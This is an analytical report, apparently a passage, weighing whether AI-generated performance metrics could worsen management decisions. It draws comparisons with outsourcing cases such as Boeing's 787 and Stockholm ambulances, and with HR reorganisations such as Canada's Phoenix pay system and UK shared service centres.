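# Whether AI-generated performance metrics could worsen management decisions as outsourcing and HR reorganisations have

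## What is the argument, and what counts as an AI-generated performance metric?

Employers judge staff, teams and projects partly by numbers, and AI systems now produce some of those numbers. Wonder, an American company that runs 135 food halls, uses AI to help decide who deserves a promotion. Every six months at least a dozen coworkers rate each employee on performance, behaviour and leadership. An AI system turns the ratings and written comments into a performance report. Wonder adds a score for "value above replacement", meaning how hard it would be to replace the person with someone at the same level. Its founder, Marc Lore, said that from the report and the score, "AI basically calculates whether or not you should be promoted".

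Managers can overrule the system if they make a convincing case that it missed something, but they seldom do. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘It’s very objective’*, quotes Lore as saying that each period brings "a handful of exceptions", and fewer every time, because the model is getting smarter. That may be true, but exceptions would also become rarer if managers had stopped challenging the system, and we can't tell from Lore's account which has happened.

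The argument is that AI-generated performance metrics will lead managers to make worse decisions, as outsourcing and the reorganisation of human resources (HR) departments did. Outsourcing means paying an outside firm to do work that an organisation's own staff used to do. Both changes were meant to produce savings that managers could measure. On this account, managers pursued those savings and lost more elsewhere, and AI-generated metrics will tempt them to do the same again.

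A *performance metric* is a number used to judge how well a person, team or project is doing. Most metrics are *proxies*, measurable things that stand in for what the organisation wants but cannot measure directly. Wonder, for example, uses coworkers' ratings as a proxy for how much an employee would contribute in a bigger job. A metric becomes a *target* once the organisation attaches reward, penalty or standing to it. *Gaming* a metric means raising it in ways that add little or nothing to what it stands for. Coworkers who agreed to give one another top marks would be gaming Wonder's ratings, though nobody has reported that this happens.

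### Goodhart's law

A measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who first made the point about the money supply. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of work he presented in 1975, Goodhart (1984) described the trouble that followed the British authorities' adoption of a new approach to monetary management in 1971. Central banks had found steady statistical relationships between the amount of money in circulation and the rest of the economy, and had tried to use them to guide policy. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for whichever measure of money a central bank had picked as its target. Goodhart concluded that a regularity of this sort "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

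A University of Cambridge page on the law gives a reason: financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset. Control one kind of money and banks will make another. (Lopopolo (2026), in *A 50-year-old economics law*, applies the law to AI use at work but gives Goodhart's subject as inflation targets. His subject was targets for money.)

The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument in 1979. He wrote that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. The claim about distortion goes further than Goodhart's. A school that drills its pupils for one test makes the score less informative, and may also make their education worse.

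The wording of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her immediate subject was examination performance, according to FORRT's glossary entry for researchers, *Goodhart’s Law*.

Strathern's sentence is catchier than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim. Taken literally, it would make every sales bonus a mistake. None of the three versions shows that managers decide worse with a metric than without one. A measure can lose half its value under pressure and still be better than what the manager had before, and formal models of proxy failure try to identify when it is.

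### Three kinds of figure

Talk of "AI metrics" runs together three things that can go wrong in quite different ways.

The first is the *AI-generated metric* proper, a performance figure that an AI system produces by scoring, classifying, summarising or estimating. Call centres are the clearest example. Supervisors there used to listen to a sample of each agent's calls. Software can now go through all of them and perform sentiment analysis, which classifies the emotional tone of a conversation. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 UK call-centre workers in November 2025. They found that 81.3 per cent of agents in telecoms and finance worked under constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis. Union representatives told them that the scores can move the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40 per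 cent. Some agents saw their scores drop without explanation. Managers typically tell staff that the software analyses only the technical content of a call, but many representatives suspected that it also reacts to tone or accent.

Delivery drivers get scores as well. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move* (Waite, 2026) describes a Domino's in North Texas where an app from Drivosity rates every trip from 0 to 100 on acceleration, braking, cornering and speed. Corrin Kearney, who drives for the store and also has to write up other drivers, said anyone below 85 gets a written warning and eventually loses access to the Domino's system. Braking hard to avoid a crash can lower the score. This is one worker's account, and neither Domino's nor Drivosity responded to it.

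An *AI-use count*, by contrast, measures how much a worker uses AI and treats the total as a sign of performance. The unit is usually the query or the *token*, the small piece of text by which suppliers measure and bill the use of a language model. An ordinary usage log can supply the count, so no AI is needed to produce it. The count contains no assessment of anyone's work, so it cannot misjudge that work, but it can reward activity that has no value, as some employers found when they ranked staff on token leaderboards.

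Tim Seamans, vice president of AI acceleration at the cybersecurity company Mimecast, told Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, that the company does not reward people for how much they use AI. Yet custom AI agents send Mimecast's managers regular reports on each employee's AI use and token efficiency, and employees who do not take up what Seamans calls an "AI-native mindset" would drift towards an under-delivering grade. A manager who reads a usage report before writing a review may well treat usage as performance, despite the policy.

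Then there are *AI-related estimates of business results*, such as hours saved or customer calls avoided. These look like counts, but each depends on a guess about what would have happened without AI. To say that AI saved an employee five hours, someone has to know how long the work would have taken otherwise, and an avoided call leaves no record. Often the estimate is just a person's impression. *AI reshapes management workloads and employee assessments* (Business Quarter, 2026) covers a survey in which 43 per cent of UK directors and senior managers said that AI had shortened their working day. The survey was paid for by monday.com, which sells workplace software. Employees have reasons to overstate such savings, and *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that some lie about how much AI has helped them. Mimecast gives employees no credit in reviews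 for time saved.

### The premises, and what would test them

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Outsourcing and HR reorganisations led to worse decisions.
2. They did so because managers trusted figures that left out important costs.
3. AI metrics also leave out important things, and managers trust them too.
4. So AI metrics will lead to worse decisions.

A *worse decision* here means one with a poorer outcome than the same manager would have reached without the metric. That manager may be busy and biased, and may remember little from before last month. Suppose a company promotes 100 people a year, and 20 of the promotions made with an AI report turn out badly. The report helped if the managers alone would have made 30 bad promotions, but did harm if they would have made 10. Counting the bad promotions made with the report is therefore not enough to show whether it made decisions worse.

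Existing performance reviews may be a low standard for AI-generated metrics to beat. Korn Ferry's *Is AI Mucking Up Performance Reviews?* (2025) cites a poll in which only 2 per cent of HR professionals thought that performance reviews work. Lore defends Wonder's system as a way to correct personal bias and discrimination against women and minority employees in existing reviews.

The definition also separates harm to workers from bad management decisions, two complaints that are often made together. A scoring system can be stressful or unfair to workers and still lead managers to choose well by the organisation's own standards. Stress and unfairness are serious objections in their own right, and they bear on this argument when they harm the organisation, for instance because good people leave.

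Testing Premise 1 requires comparing organisations that outsourced with similar ones that kept the work in-house. Higher total costs or poorer service at the organisations that outsourced would support the premise. Savings that remained after including the cost of supervising the supplier and repairing its mistakes would count against it. A list of disastrous contracts is not enough, because auditors and journalists are more likely to examine disasters than quiet successes.

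Premise 2 is about causes, and it could be false even if the first premise is true. Decisions can turn out badly without any failure of measurement. A payroll project can go wrong because the software was bad, and hospital cleaning can get worse because managers knowingly accepted lower quality to save money. Evidence for the premise would be business cases that omitted costs which later proved large, along with signs that managers who did count those costs chose differently. If the figures were roughly right, or if managers saw the missing costs and went ahead anyway, the premise fails and the comparison with AI no longer supports the argument.

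The claim in premise 3 that AI metrics leave things out is easy to support. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, argues that algorithmic evaluation excludes mentoring, informal leadership and creative contributions because they are hard to measure. The paper is conceptual and has no data of its own, but Korn Ferry's consultants give two concrete examples: a system that records a missed sales goal but not the three months the employee spent on a special assignment, and one that records a worker's missed meetings but not that she is on maternity leave.

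Every metric leaves something out, though, and so did the judgements that AI metrics replace. A supervisor who listened to a sample of calls did not hear the rest. The argument requires that AI metrics omit more than those judgements did, or omit things that matter more. Konjen gives a reason to doubt this: language models can take in peer feedback and the quality of communication in ways that earlier software could not.

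Ilene Gochman of Korn Ferry is sure that some leaders use AI's review material "as is", but this is an expert's hunch. Watching what managers do when they have good reason to think a score is wrong would give better evidence of whether they trust the figures. If they routinely correct such scores, the omission does little damage. This may differ between workplaces, as Pannini and Benassi found that agents in some call centres can have a manager review a badly scored call, while in others such a review is hard to get.

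It can be difficult to establish that anyone acted on a figure. Twenty-six Meta employees sued in July 2026 over their selection for layoffs. They allege that Meta relied on AI-assisted systems, including productivity scores drawn from keystrokes and screen content and dashboards of token consumption, and that their scores fell while they were on protected leave. Meta replied that human leaders made every selection, using criteria such as job level and past ratings. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the judge refused to halt the layoffs but found "serious questions going to the merits". The case is a textbook example of premise 3 only if the employees are right, since on Meta's account AI metrics played no part in the selections.

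The conclusion also does not follow automatically from the premises. AI metrics could share the flaw of the old savings figures and still have benefits those figures lacked, such as covering every call instead of the few a supervisor heard. The most direct test would compare the outcomes of similar decisions with and without the metric.

### How common these figures are

The broadest evidence comes from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a study by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It draws on a survey that asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90 per cent of managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent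 in Japan. American firms also use more of these tools. In the US, 76 per cent of managers reported ten or more, while European firms most often had between three and five.

These headline numbers overstate how common AI metrics are. The survey counts scheduling programs and software that only collects data about workers, and the tools need not use AI. Evaluation tools, which set targets, reward or sanction performance, or maintain a leaderboard, are closer to the subject of this report. According to the OECD's brief on the survey, adoption of these tools was about 90 per cent in the United States, 35 per cent across the four European countries and 11 per cent in Japan. Even these figures are not a strict upper limit for AI scoring, because the survey classifies software that tracks the content or tone of calls as monitoring rather than evaluation.

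Sixty per cent of the same managers said the tools had improved their decisions, and they credited more information, greater speed and more autonomy. This is weak evidence against the argument, since a manager who trusts a misleading figure will also feel well informed. Nearly two-thirds of the managers had at least one worry about the tools, and 27 per cent said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations.

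The survey appeared in February 2025, which is old for this field. Later figures are less reliable, and several come from companies with products to sell. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*, from October 2026, cites a Headway survey of 1,000 managers in which 33 per cent had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. In a similar survey a year earlier, 41 per cent had drafted or revised a review with AI. The questions differed, so the drop may not be real. HiBob, which sells HR software, gave a figure of 50 per cent for AI informing decisions on pay rises, in research that The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* covered in November 2026.

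A manager who asks a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph of feedback has not used an AI-generated metric, and "informing" a pay decision could mean almost anything. None of these surveys measures how often a score from an AI system changes what happens to someone. AI is also making older ways of judging people, such as reading their work, less reliable, which gives managers another reason to want a number. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026), which draws on another survey that monday.com commissioned, reports that managers in Singapore struggle to tell how much of the work under review came from the employee and how much from AI.

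## Has outsourcing made organisations perform worse?

On average, firms that outsource perform better. A 2022 meta-analysis of 106 studies, spanning 1992 to 2019 and containing 121 separate samples, found a positive link between outsourcing and firm performance. The link was about as strong in services as in manufacturing, and stronger when the supplier was abroad. It was also stronger for non-core activities than for core ones, so a carmaker would have better prospects outsourcing its office cleaning than its engine design.

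Awe, Kulangara and Henderson (2018), in *Outsourcing and firm performance*, had already reached a similar result from a smaller set of 51 findings in 24 articles. But when they analysed each outsourced function separately, only IT outsourcing had a significant effect.

Reading the studies one at a time gives a gloomier impression. Lahiri (2016), in *Does Outsourcing Really Improve Firm Performance?*, reviewed 57 articles from two decades and found every kind of result: gains, losses, mixtures of the two, no effect, and effects that depended on circumstances. Only 18 of the 57 found clear benefits, by the count of Jain, Kedia and colleagues (2016), in *Does Outsourcing Create Shareholder Wealth?*

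The review and the meta-analyses can both be right. If outsourcing helps a little and each study covers a few dozen firms, most of the studies will be too small to distinguish the gain from chance and will report no significant effect. Pooling their results can make the gain detectable. But the pooled average can be positive even if outsourcing was disastrous for a sizeable minority of firms.

The average also doesn't show that outsourcing caused the better performance. Firms choose whether to outsource, and a well-run firm is likely to be more profitable anyway and better at picking suppliers. Firms that outsourced badly may have failed before anyone studied them. Other biases make outsourcing look worse than it is, since a firm already in trouble may outsource to cut costs and its poor results may then be blamed on outsourcing. Strange and Magnani (2017), in *The Performance Consequences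 of Manufacturing Outsourcing*, reviewed the research on manufacturers and judged that many of the studies had flawed designs.

Share prices are inconclusive evidence of how outsourcing affects performance. Jain and colleagues collected 3,551 outsourcing decisions that firms in 22 countries announced between 1991 and 2015. Investors reacted favourably overall, but unfavourably after the financial crisis of 2007. Share prices on the day of an announcement reflect what investors expect, and investors may overlook the same costs that managers do. The paper also quotes a 2015 survey in which 77 per cent of buyers said that, given another chance, they would pick a different provider or negotiate different terms. These buyers regretted their choice of supplier or the contract terms, but they may still have preferred outsourcing to doing the work in-house.

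So premise 1 does not hold as a general claim about outsourcing. It could still be true that some outsourcing decisions did harm and that the figures managers relied on made those decisions look good.

### How outsourcing can flatter the figures

If a company with 1,000 employees and revenue of $200 million moves 200 of them to a supplier, its revenue per employee immediately rises from $200,000 to $250,000, even though nobody is working any better and the supplier may charge more than the company saves in wages. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, gives a similar example in From Day One's *If Jobs Have Gotten Worse, You Can Blame Financial Accounting* (2023), in which a company that judges itself by cost per employee can immediately appear more successful by cutting headcount.

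Ratios of profit to assets have the same weakness. Return on net assets (RONA) is profit divided by net assets, which are roughly the value of what a company uses in its business minus what it owes. Suppose another company earns $30 million a year on net assets of $200 million, a return of 15 per cent. One of its plants accounts for $80 million of those assets and makes parts for $8 million a year less than it would cost to buy them, a return of 10 per cent.

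If the company sells the plant for $80 million, pays the money out to shareholders and buys the parts instead, its profit falls to $22 million and its net assets to $120 million. RONA rises to 18.3 per cent. But if the shareholders can earn only 7 per cent elsewhere, their $80 million brings in $5.6 million a year instead of $8 million, so they are worse off even though RONA has risen.

This happens because any activity that earns less than the company's average pulls the ratio down, so getting rid of it raises the ratio whether or not the activity was worth having. Even when calculated honestly and correctly, the ratio doesn't show whether to sell the plant.

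Accounting rules also encourage outsourcing. In *How Financial Accounting Screws Up HR* (2023), Cappelli argues that American standards treat employees, and spending on them, as expenses or liabilities rather than assets. This discourages training and encourages firms to use leased workers or people who are not employees at all. The Center On Executive Compensation's *Wharton Professor Calls for Required Human Capital Accounting Disclosure* explains that a company can spread the cost of a machine or software over the years it expects to use it, but has to treat training as an expense.

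Outsiders have little chance of correcting for this because, according to Knowledge at Wharton, companies that follow these standards report almost nothing about their labour costs. An investor who sees the wage bill shrink can't easily tell what knowledge left with the staff. All this gives firms a reason to prefer outside labour, but it doesn't show how often they used it when they should have employed people.

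### Boeing and the 787

The best-known warning about such figures came from John Hart-Smith, a senior engineer at Boeing, in a paper he gave at a company symposium in St. Louis in February 2001. *Out-Sourced Profits* (Hart-Smith, 2001) called return on net assets (RONA) a worthy goal but a dangerous performance metric, and blamed it and similar measures for excessive outsourcing in the aircraft industry.

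Hart-Smith argues that outsourcing adds to overhead, the general costs that a company spreads across its products. When an aircraft maker outsources a part, its own staff then have to write a more exact specification, arrange transport, check quality at the supplier's factory and rework parts that don't fit. He says accounting practice did not allow the company to charge these costs to the outsourced part, since it was no longer an in-house job. The company put them into overhead instead and spread them over the work it still did itself.

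Suppose a part costs $10 million a year to make in-house. A supplier offers it for $9 million, but managing the supplier costs another $2 million, so outsourcing loses the company $1 million a year. Its books show a $1 million saving on the part and $2 million of extra cost on everything else. The remaining in-house work now looks more expensive, which becomes a reason to outsource that too. Hart-Smith described the absurd extreme, in which a firm has outsourced all its manufacturing and the overhead is charged to sales and product support.

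Other losses from outsourcing don't appear in the accounts, because accounting systems don't record improvements that were too expensive to make. Hart-Smith took part in a cost-reduction study in which about 90 per cent of the suggestions would have saved money if not for the one-off cost of making the change. He wrote that few of these costs would have mattered if the work had still been in-house.

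Hart-Smith still thought outsourcing made sense for engines and avionics (an aircraft's electronics), where a few specialist firms serve every manufacturer, and for precision parts that need expensive machines, if the supplier has spare capacity on them. His evidence against wider outsourcing came largely from his years at Douglas Aircraft, where he said the suppliers on the DC-10 airliner made all the profits while Douglas absorbed the overruns.

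Boeing then outsourced far more on its next new airliner, the 787. It gave suppliers looser specifications than before and had them draw up their own detailed designs, and some passed that work on to subcontractors. Some pieces did not fit together. By early 2011 the plane was about three years late and billions of dollars over budget, according to the Los Angeles Times' *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*. Hart-Smith had predicted that Boeing would end up buying out suppliers that got into serious trouble. In 2009 Boeing spent about $1 billion to take over a struggling fuselage plant from one supplier, Vought.

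Jim Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, admitted to students at Seattle University in January 2011 that Boeing had given work to firms that had never handled such technology and had then failed to supervise them. He said that recovering from this cost far more than keeping the key technologies closer to home would have. The columnist Michael Hiltzik (2011), in *How Boeing exported jobs and imported headaches*, attributes the error to the use of return on net assets (RONA) to judge outsourcing, and Albaugh told the students that chasing RONA had contributed to it.

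Few cases fit premise 2 better, the claim that managers went wrong because they trusted figures that left out important costs. Albaugh, an executive well placed to know, named the metric. But the delay had other causes too. The 787's new design and materials made it harder to build, and machinists went on strike for two months in 2008. Albaugh was also judging with hindsight, and there was no 787 built in-house for comparison.

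Hart-Smith's paper set out the missing costs for Boeing's managers years before the trouble began. The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003) reports that the engineers and managers who first heard the paper received it well. Hart-Smith later said that everyone seemed to get the message "except top management". Albaugh's account suggests why. "We didn't want to make the investment that needed to be made," he said, so Boeing asked its partners to make it.

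If Boeing's leaders mainly wanted to avoid tying up capital, RONA may have reflected that preference more than it caused it. In that case, a better metric would have helped less than the story suggests. I suspect RONA did both, and that by rewarding factory sales it made it easier for leaders to ignore an engineer who advised against them.

### When the contract measures the wrong thing

Company accounts are a poor source of evidence about harm to customers. Public services offer better evidence, because governments often record what happened to the people who used the services.

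In Stockholm County, private firms and a public company ran ambulances side by side. Dispatchers were supposed to send the nearest ambulance regardless of who owned it, and patients could not choose. *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) compared patients who had called from the same residential block, an area of about 190 by 140 metres. Which kind of ambulance these patients got was largely a matter of chance, so the comparison is close to an experiment.

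The private ambulances cost less and did better on what the contracts measured. They responded to a dispatch 8 per cent faster and reached the patient 7 per cent faster. The county monitored these times and could fine a firm whose crews were slow to set off, but it did not fine firms for deaths. About 31 per cent of patients died within three years, and the risk was 0.42 percentage points higher for those who got a private ambulance. Knutsson and Tyrefors estimate that this meant roughly 420 additional deaths for each year of the contracts. By their conservative estimate, the healthy life lost was worth a quarter of the cost of the ambulance service, considerably more than outsourcing had saved.

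They also found that missed diagnoses were a likely reason. Private crews left 32 per cent more patients at home and recorded fewer cases of heart and circulatory disease, although the two groups of patients were alike. The crews did not differ on cardiac arrest, which is hard to misdiagnose. The private firms relied more on long hours, overtime and temporary staff, and gave less training on the job. Some of the staffing comparisons are too imprecise to be strong evidence, but they are consistent with missed diagnoses.

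A county official who looked only at cost and response times would have called this outsourcing a success. This case fits the narrower version of premise 1, and the usual objection, that the private provider received sicker patients, is weak here.

The result does not carry over to all public services, or even to all health care. In *Privatization and Quality* (2014), Bergman, Johansson and colleagues studied how opening Swedish elderly care to private providers affected deaths from 1990 to 2009. Knutsson and Tyrefors cite this research as finding lower mortality in private nursing homes, and a German study as finding that for-profit hospitals did at least as well as public ones. They suggest that choice may explain the difference, since families can avoid a bad nursing home but emergency patients do not choose their ambulance firm.

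The English evidence is much broader but weaker. *Outsourcing health-care services to the private sector and treatable mortality rates* (Goodair and Reeves, 2022) uses records of some 646,000 contracts, worth £204 billion, from 173 regional health boards of the National Health Service (NHS) for 2013 to 2020. It matches supplier names to registers to estimate how much of the money went to for-profit companies, and compares this with deaths from causes that good health care can treat. More outsourcing was associated with more such deaths.

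But the health boards did not outsource at random. A board whose hospitals were already struggling might have bought more care from private firms, and would have had more deaths anyway. *Value-based care as a solution to resolve the open debate* objects that the study had no data on how complex patients' conditions were or which services the companies supplied. It also cites Spain, where bypass patients died less often in outsourced hospitals than in publicly managed ones, after adjustment for surgical risk and other illnesses. Goodair and Reeves themselves said that their data could not establish cause.

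A follow-up study, *‘Two sides of the same coin’?*, examined one rival explanation, that budget cuts drove both the outsourcing and the deaths. It found no geographic link between the level of public funding and the level of outsourcing. This makes budget cuts a less likely explanation but does not answer the other objections.

### Management fashion

Managers can also outsource because other firms do, without trusting any figure. The fullest account of such fashions is *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996), which defines a management fashion as a "relatively transitory collective belief" that a technique "leads rational management progress". Consultants, gurus, business schools and the business press spread the belief.

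Abrahamson starts from the fact that it is often unclear which methods work. People outside a firm still expect its managers to be rational, by using efficient means to important ends, and progressive, by using better methods than last decade's. Managers who can't prove they are either can use a technique that everyone currently believes to be both, though that belief can't last long because progress requires novelty.

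His example was quality circles, small groups of workers who meet to discuss how to improve quality. Nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting them between 1980 and 1982. By 1987, more than 80 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies that had adopted them in the 1980s had dropped them.

Abrahamson notes that managers adopt new techniques to solve real problems as well as to follow fashion, and that some of these techniques help.

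In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) tested whether fashionable management techniques improve company performance. They studied quality programmes, work teams and employee empowerment at 100 of the largest American industrial companies in the 1995 Fortune 500. They counted press articles that linked each company to these techniques, once relative to the company's size and once as a share of all its coverage. Because press coverage may not reflect what companies actually do, they also used other researchers' interviews with managers to identify which companies had seriously put total quality management into practice, and found that 36 of the 100 had.

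Staw and Epstein measured economic performance by averaging return on assets, return on equity and return on sales. The companies most associated with the techniques did no better. In a simple one-year comparison, those with a larger share of such coverage did worse, but that result disappeared when Staw and Epstein accounted for earlier performance and followed the companies over three to five years. Serious quality programmes made no measurable difference either.

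The fashionable companies did, however, score higher for general admiration, innovation and quality of management in *Fortune* magazine's survey of executives and financial analysts, even after adjustment for size and financial performance. Their chief executives also got higher salaries and bonuses, but not more long-term pay, which companies usually tie to performance goals. Boards therefore seem to have rewarded fashion only when they had discretion over pay. This suggests that discretion is not always wiser than a metric.

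Staw and Epstein acknowledge that the null result on performance has limits. A quality programme in three factories may help those factories without showing up in the accounts of a company that has sixty. Fewer defects or lower staff turnover might not show up there either. And if nearly every large company adopts a technique, comparing large companies will reveal little about its value.

The larger problem for the argument about AI metrics is that Staw and Epstein did not study outsourcing. Wang's later paper, *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, comes a little closer. It followed 109 large companies and eight IT fashions, including application service providers, which are outside firms that run software for their customers. When the press linked a company more often to a rising fashion, its reputation score went up the next year, even if it had not invested in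 the technology.

If outsourcing brought similar rewards, an executive could gain from it within a year or so, long before anyone knew whether the parts would fit. The decision might then be bad for the company even though nobody relied on a misleading number, and premise 2 would be wrong about the cause. Nobody knows how much of the spread of outsourcing was fashion, but the positive average in the meta-analyses suggests that fashion wasn't the only reason.

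## What went wrong when HR and payroll were reorganised?

The savings expected from HR reorganisations were as easy to count as those from outsourcing. From the 2000s, the British and Canadian governments moved payroll and other routine HR work from individual departments to *shared service centres*, offices that do the same job for many departments. One centre with good software should need fewer staff to pay the same number of employees.

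Public auditors later examined these projects closely, and in Canada they read the emails of ten senior executives. Their reports show which figures managers had when they made decisions, information that company accounts seldom include.

### The forecast behind Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, ran two projects. One moved payroll work for 46 departments and agencies to a new pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The other gave all 101 departments and agencies new software called Phoenix. The government expected to save about C$70 million a year from 2016–17.

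Most of that saving depended on a forecast about pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), each adviser handled 184 employees' files on average before the change. The department expected 200 after centralisation and at least 400 once Phoenix was running. At 400 files each, 460 advisers in Miramichi could look after all 184,000 employees of the 46 departments, which could then do without about 1,200 adviser positions of their own. (Even the starting figure looks doubtful. Dividing 184,000 employees by 1,200 positions gives about 153 each, though some of those positions may have been vacant.)

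The department moved the first 92,000 files to Miramichi before Phoenix was ready, assuming that each adviser could manage 200. By July 2015 it knew that they could manage only about 150 each, or 69,000 in total. Many experienced advisers had not moved to Miramichi, and their replacements lacked training.

The three executives who ran the project did not change the forecast or hire more advisers, and they sent Miramichi the other 92,000 files. To meet the forecast of 400 files each, advisers would now have to handle 2.7 times as many as they could manage.

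In Hart-Smith's account of Boeing, the accounting system hid the cost of outsourcing, but the problem at Miramichi was visible. Seven months before Phoenix went live, the executives had a simple and accurate number that contradicted their forecast. They did not act on it, so a better metric would probably not have helped them.

### Dashboards that said everyone was ready

Before the launch, the department asked every other department and agency to fill in a checklist about its preparations, and condensed the answers into readiness dashboards. The February 2016 dashboards rated departments and agencies as ready, but the January checklists had shown serious problems. Data in departments' HR systems did not match the data in Phoenix, and errors in the transfer from the old system put hundreds of employees at risk of getting the wrong pay or none. When the auditors asked how the department had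 calculated some of the dashboard measures, officials could not explain the calculations or say what data they had used.

Fourteen departments and agencies also raised significant concerns in January. Gartner, a consulting company, reported on 11 February that Phoenix might not pay people accurately and on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay, and running the old system alongside the new one. The executives did not consider this advice before the launch. They had a favourable outside review, but they had helped write its interview questions and approved a list of interviewees that contained only project staff.

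On 18 February the executives told the deputy minister, the department's most senior official, that everything was ready. He had no other source of information about the project. Phoenix went live six days later.

Premise 2, that bad decisions come from trusting incomplete figures, fits the deputy minister better than the executives. The executives knew about the defects, but the deputy minister may have had no evidence except their misleading summary.

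The reorganisation did lasting damage. In April 2016, 30 per cent of employees paid through Phoenix had a pay error, and a year later 51 per cent did. By June 2017, the errors totalled more than C$520 million in pay that employees were owed or had to repay.

The backlog still exists. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) counted more than 233,000 late pay transactions at the end of September 2025, two-thirds of them over a year old. In 2024–25, 29 per cent of employees had an error in their basic pay or in the extra pay for filling in for a superior. The government now plans to replace Phoenix and 30 separate HR systems at an estimated cost of C$4.2 billion, equal to 60 years of the savings it had expected. The estimate excludes departments' costs of moving to the new system.

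### What the auditors blame

The auditors put most of the blame on how the executives ran the project. In 2012 IBM, which the department had hired to help build Phoenix, said the work would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the ability to process retroactive pay. They also left some functions untested, cut the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two, and did not recalculate the expected savings.

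The auditors checked 111 of the functions that pay advisers needed at launch and found that 30 were missing. A fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. The executives had also cancelled a trial with one department because the software had major defects and there was no time to reschedule without delaying the launch. Nobody independent of the project reported to the deputy minister. The department's internal auditors had intended to audit Phoenix four times but never did.

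According to the auditors, Phoenix's executives put budget and schedule ahead of what the system had to do. Targets were therefore part of the problem, because a budget and a launch date are easy to check, and dropping functions is a quick way to meet both. The executives planned to add the functions later, so they may not have seen this as cheating. Misleading figures were only one cause among several, since an accurate dashboard would not have supplied the missing functions or trained the advisers.

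The auditors looked at the efficiencies the department expected from centralisation but not at the events that led to it, so they can't settle whether a single pay centre was a bad idea or a reasonable one that the department carried out badly. They note that centralisation was already causing unprocessed requests to pile up before Phoenix, which suggests that it did some harm of its own.

### Britain's shared service centres

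British government departments have been trying to share HR and finance work since 2004, when an official review recommended it to cut costs. Eight large shared service centres followed, and the National Audit Office's *Efficiency and reform in government corporate functions through shared service centres* (2012) examined five. The five had cost £1.4 billion to build and run, instead of the planned £0.9 billion. They should have produced a net benefit of £159 million by then, but only the Ministry of Justice's centre could show that it had broken even.

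Two other centres were still tracking their benefits. Together they had a net cost of £255 million, which was £162 million more than planned for that stage. Nobody was tracking benefits at the remaining two. The Ministry of Justice also stopped tracking them once its centre had broken even, though it was then saving £33 million a year.

The auditors also wanted to compare how well the centres worked, but found no benchmarks or metrics for doing so and had to devise their own scoring system. A parliamentary committee had called for regular benchmarking in 2008. Without it, a department could not easily tell whether its centre was expensive. Annual running costs ranged from £500 per user at the largest centre to £1,600 at one with less than a tenth as many users. One of the auditors' main complaints was that managers measured too little, which makes it harder to cite these centres as a warning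 against metrics.

The National Audit Office found other causes that had little to do with measurement. Departments could choose whether to join, and three of the five centres attracted fewer customers than planned. Departments that joined insisted on their own procedures. The Ministry of Justice's centre ran two software systems for two customers, which removed much of the benefit of sharing.

The government tried again with two centres run by private contractors. The National Audit Office's *Shared service centres* (2016) put the savings at £90 million over two and a half years, against a forecast of about £128 million a year. Departments had invested £94 million, and only 2 of 26 organisations had moved to the new common software. The Cabinet Office, which co-ordinated the programme, had no overall business case and had never reconciled the departments' savings estimates with its own total.

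The auditors concluded that the programme had not achieved value for money. It fell short of its forecast, but that doesn't mean it did harm. It saved £90 million on an investment of £94 million, which is close to breaking even, and more savings were still to come. The Department for Transport paid less than before, and by its own measures the service was no worse. If the alternative was to leave everything as it was, the results of sharing services by 2016 look disappointing but not disastrous.

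A third strategy, from 2021, sorts departments into five groups, each with its own centre. The National Audit Office's *Update on government shared services* (2026) reports that the Treasury has committed £1.15 billion and that the expected net benefit is £1.0 billion over the programme's life. The Cabinet Office tracks progress on a dashboard but can't force anyone to send it data, so the quality varies widely. One part of the dashboard follows other government IT programmes that could disrupt the new centres. In October 2025, 31 of the 64 entries in that part were red and another 21 were missing, though the gaps were visible, unlike those in the Phoenix dashboards.

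Jerome Glass, the official in charge of the strategy, defended the tool at the hearing recorded in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He called it one of the "big points of progress" and said that the data were getting much better. He also said that the latest £900 million or so of funding could bring benefits of more than £4 billion.

After questions from the committee, the Cabinet Office acknowledged that the second figure, its estimate of £4.3 billion over 15 years, "does not account for costs", and it could not say what the total costs would be, according to Computer Weekly's *PAC worried shared services strategy set to fail* (2026). Officials used the estimate to defend the programme, but there is no sign that it was why the government adopted it. The government had chosen the strategy years earlier, and the business cases for the individual centres do count costs.

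### Measures that stop the clock

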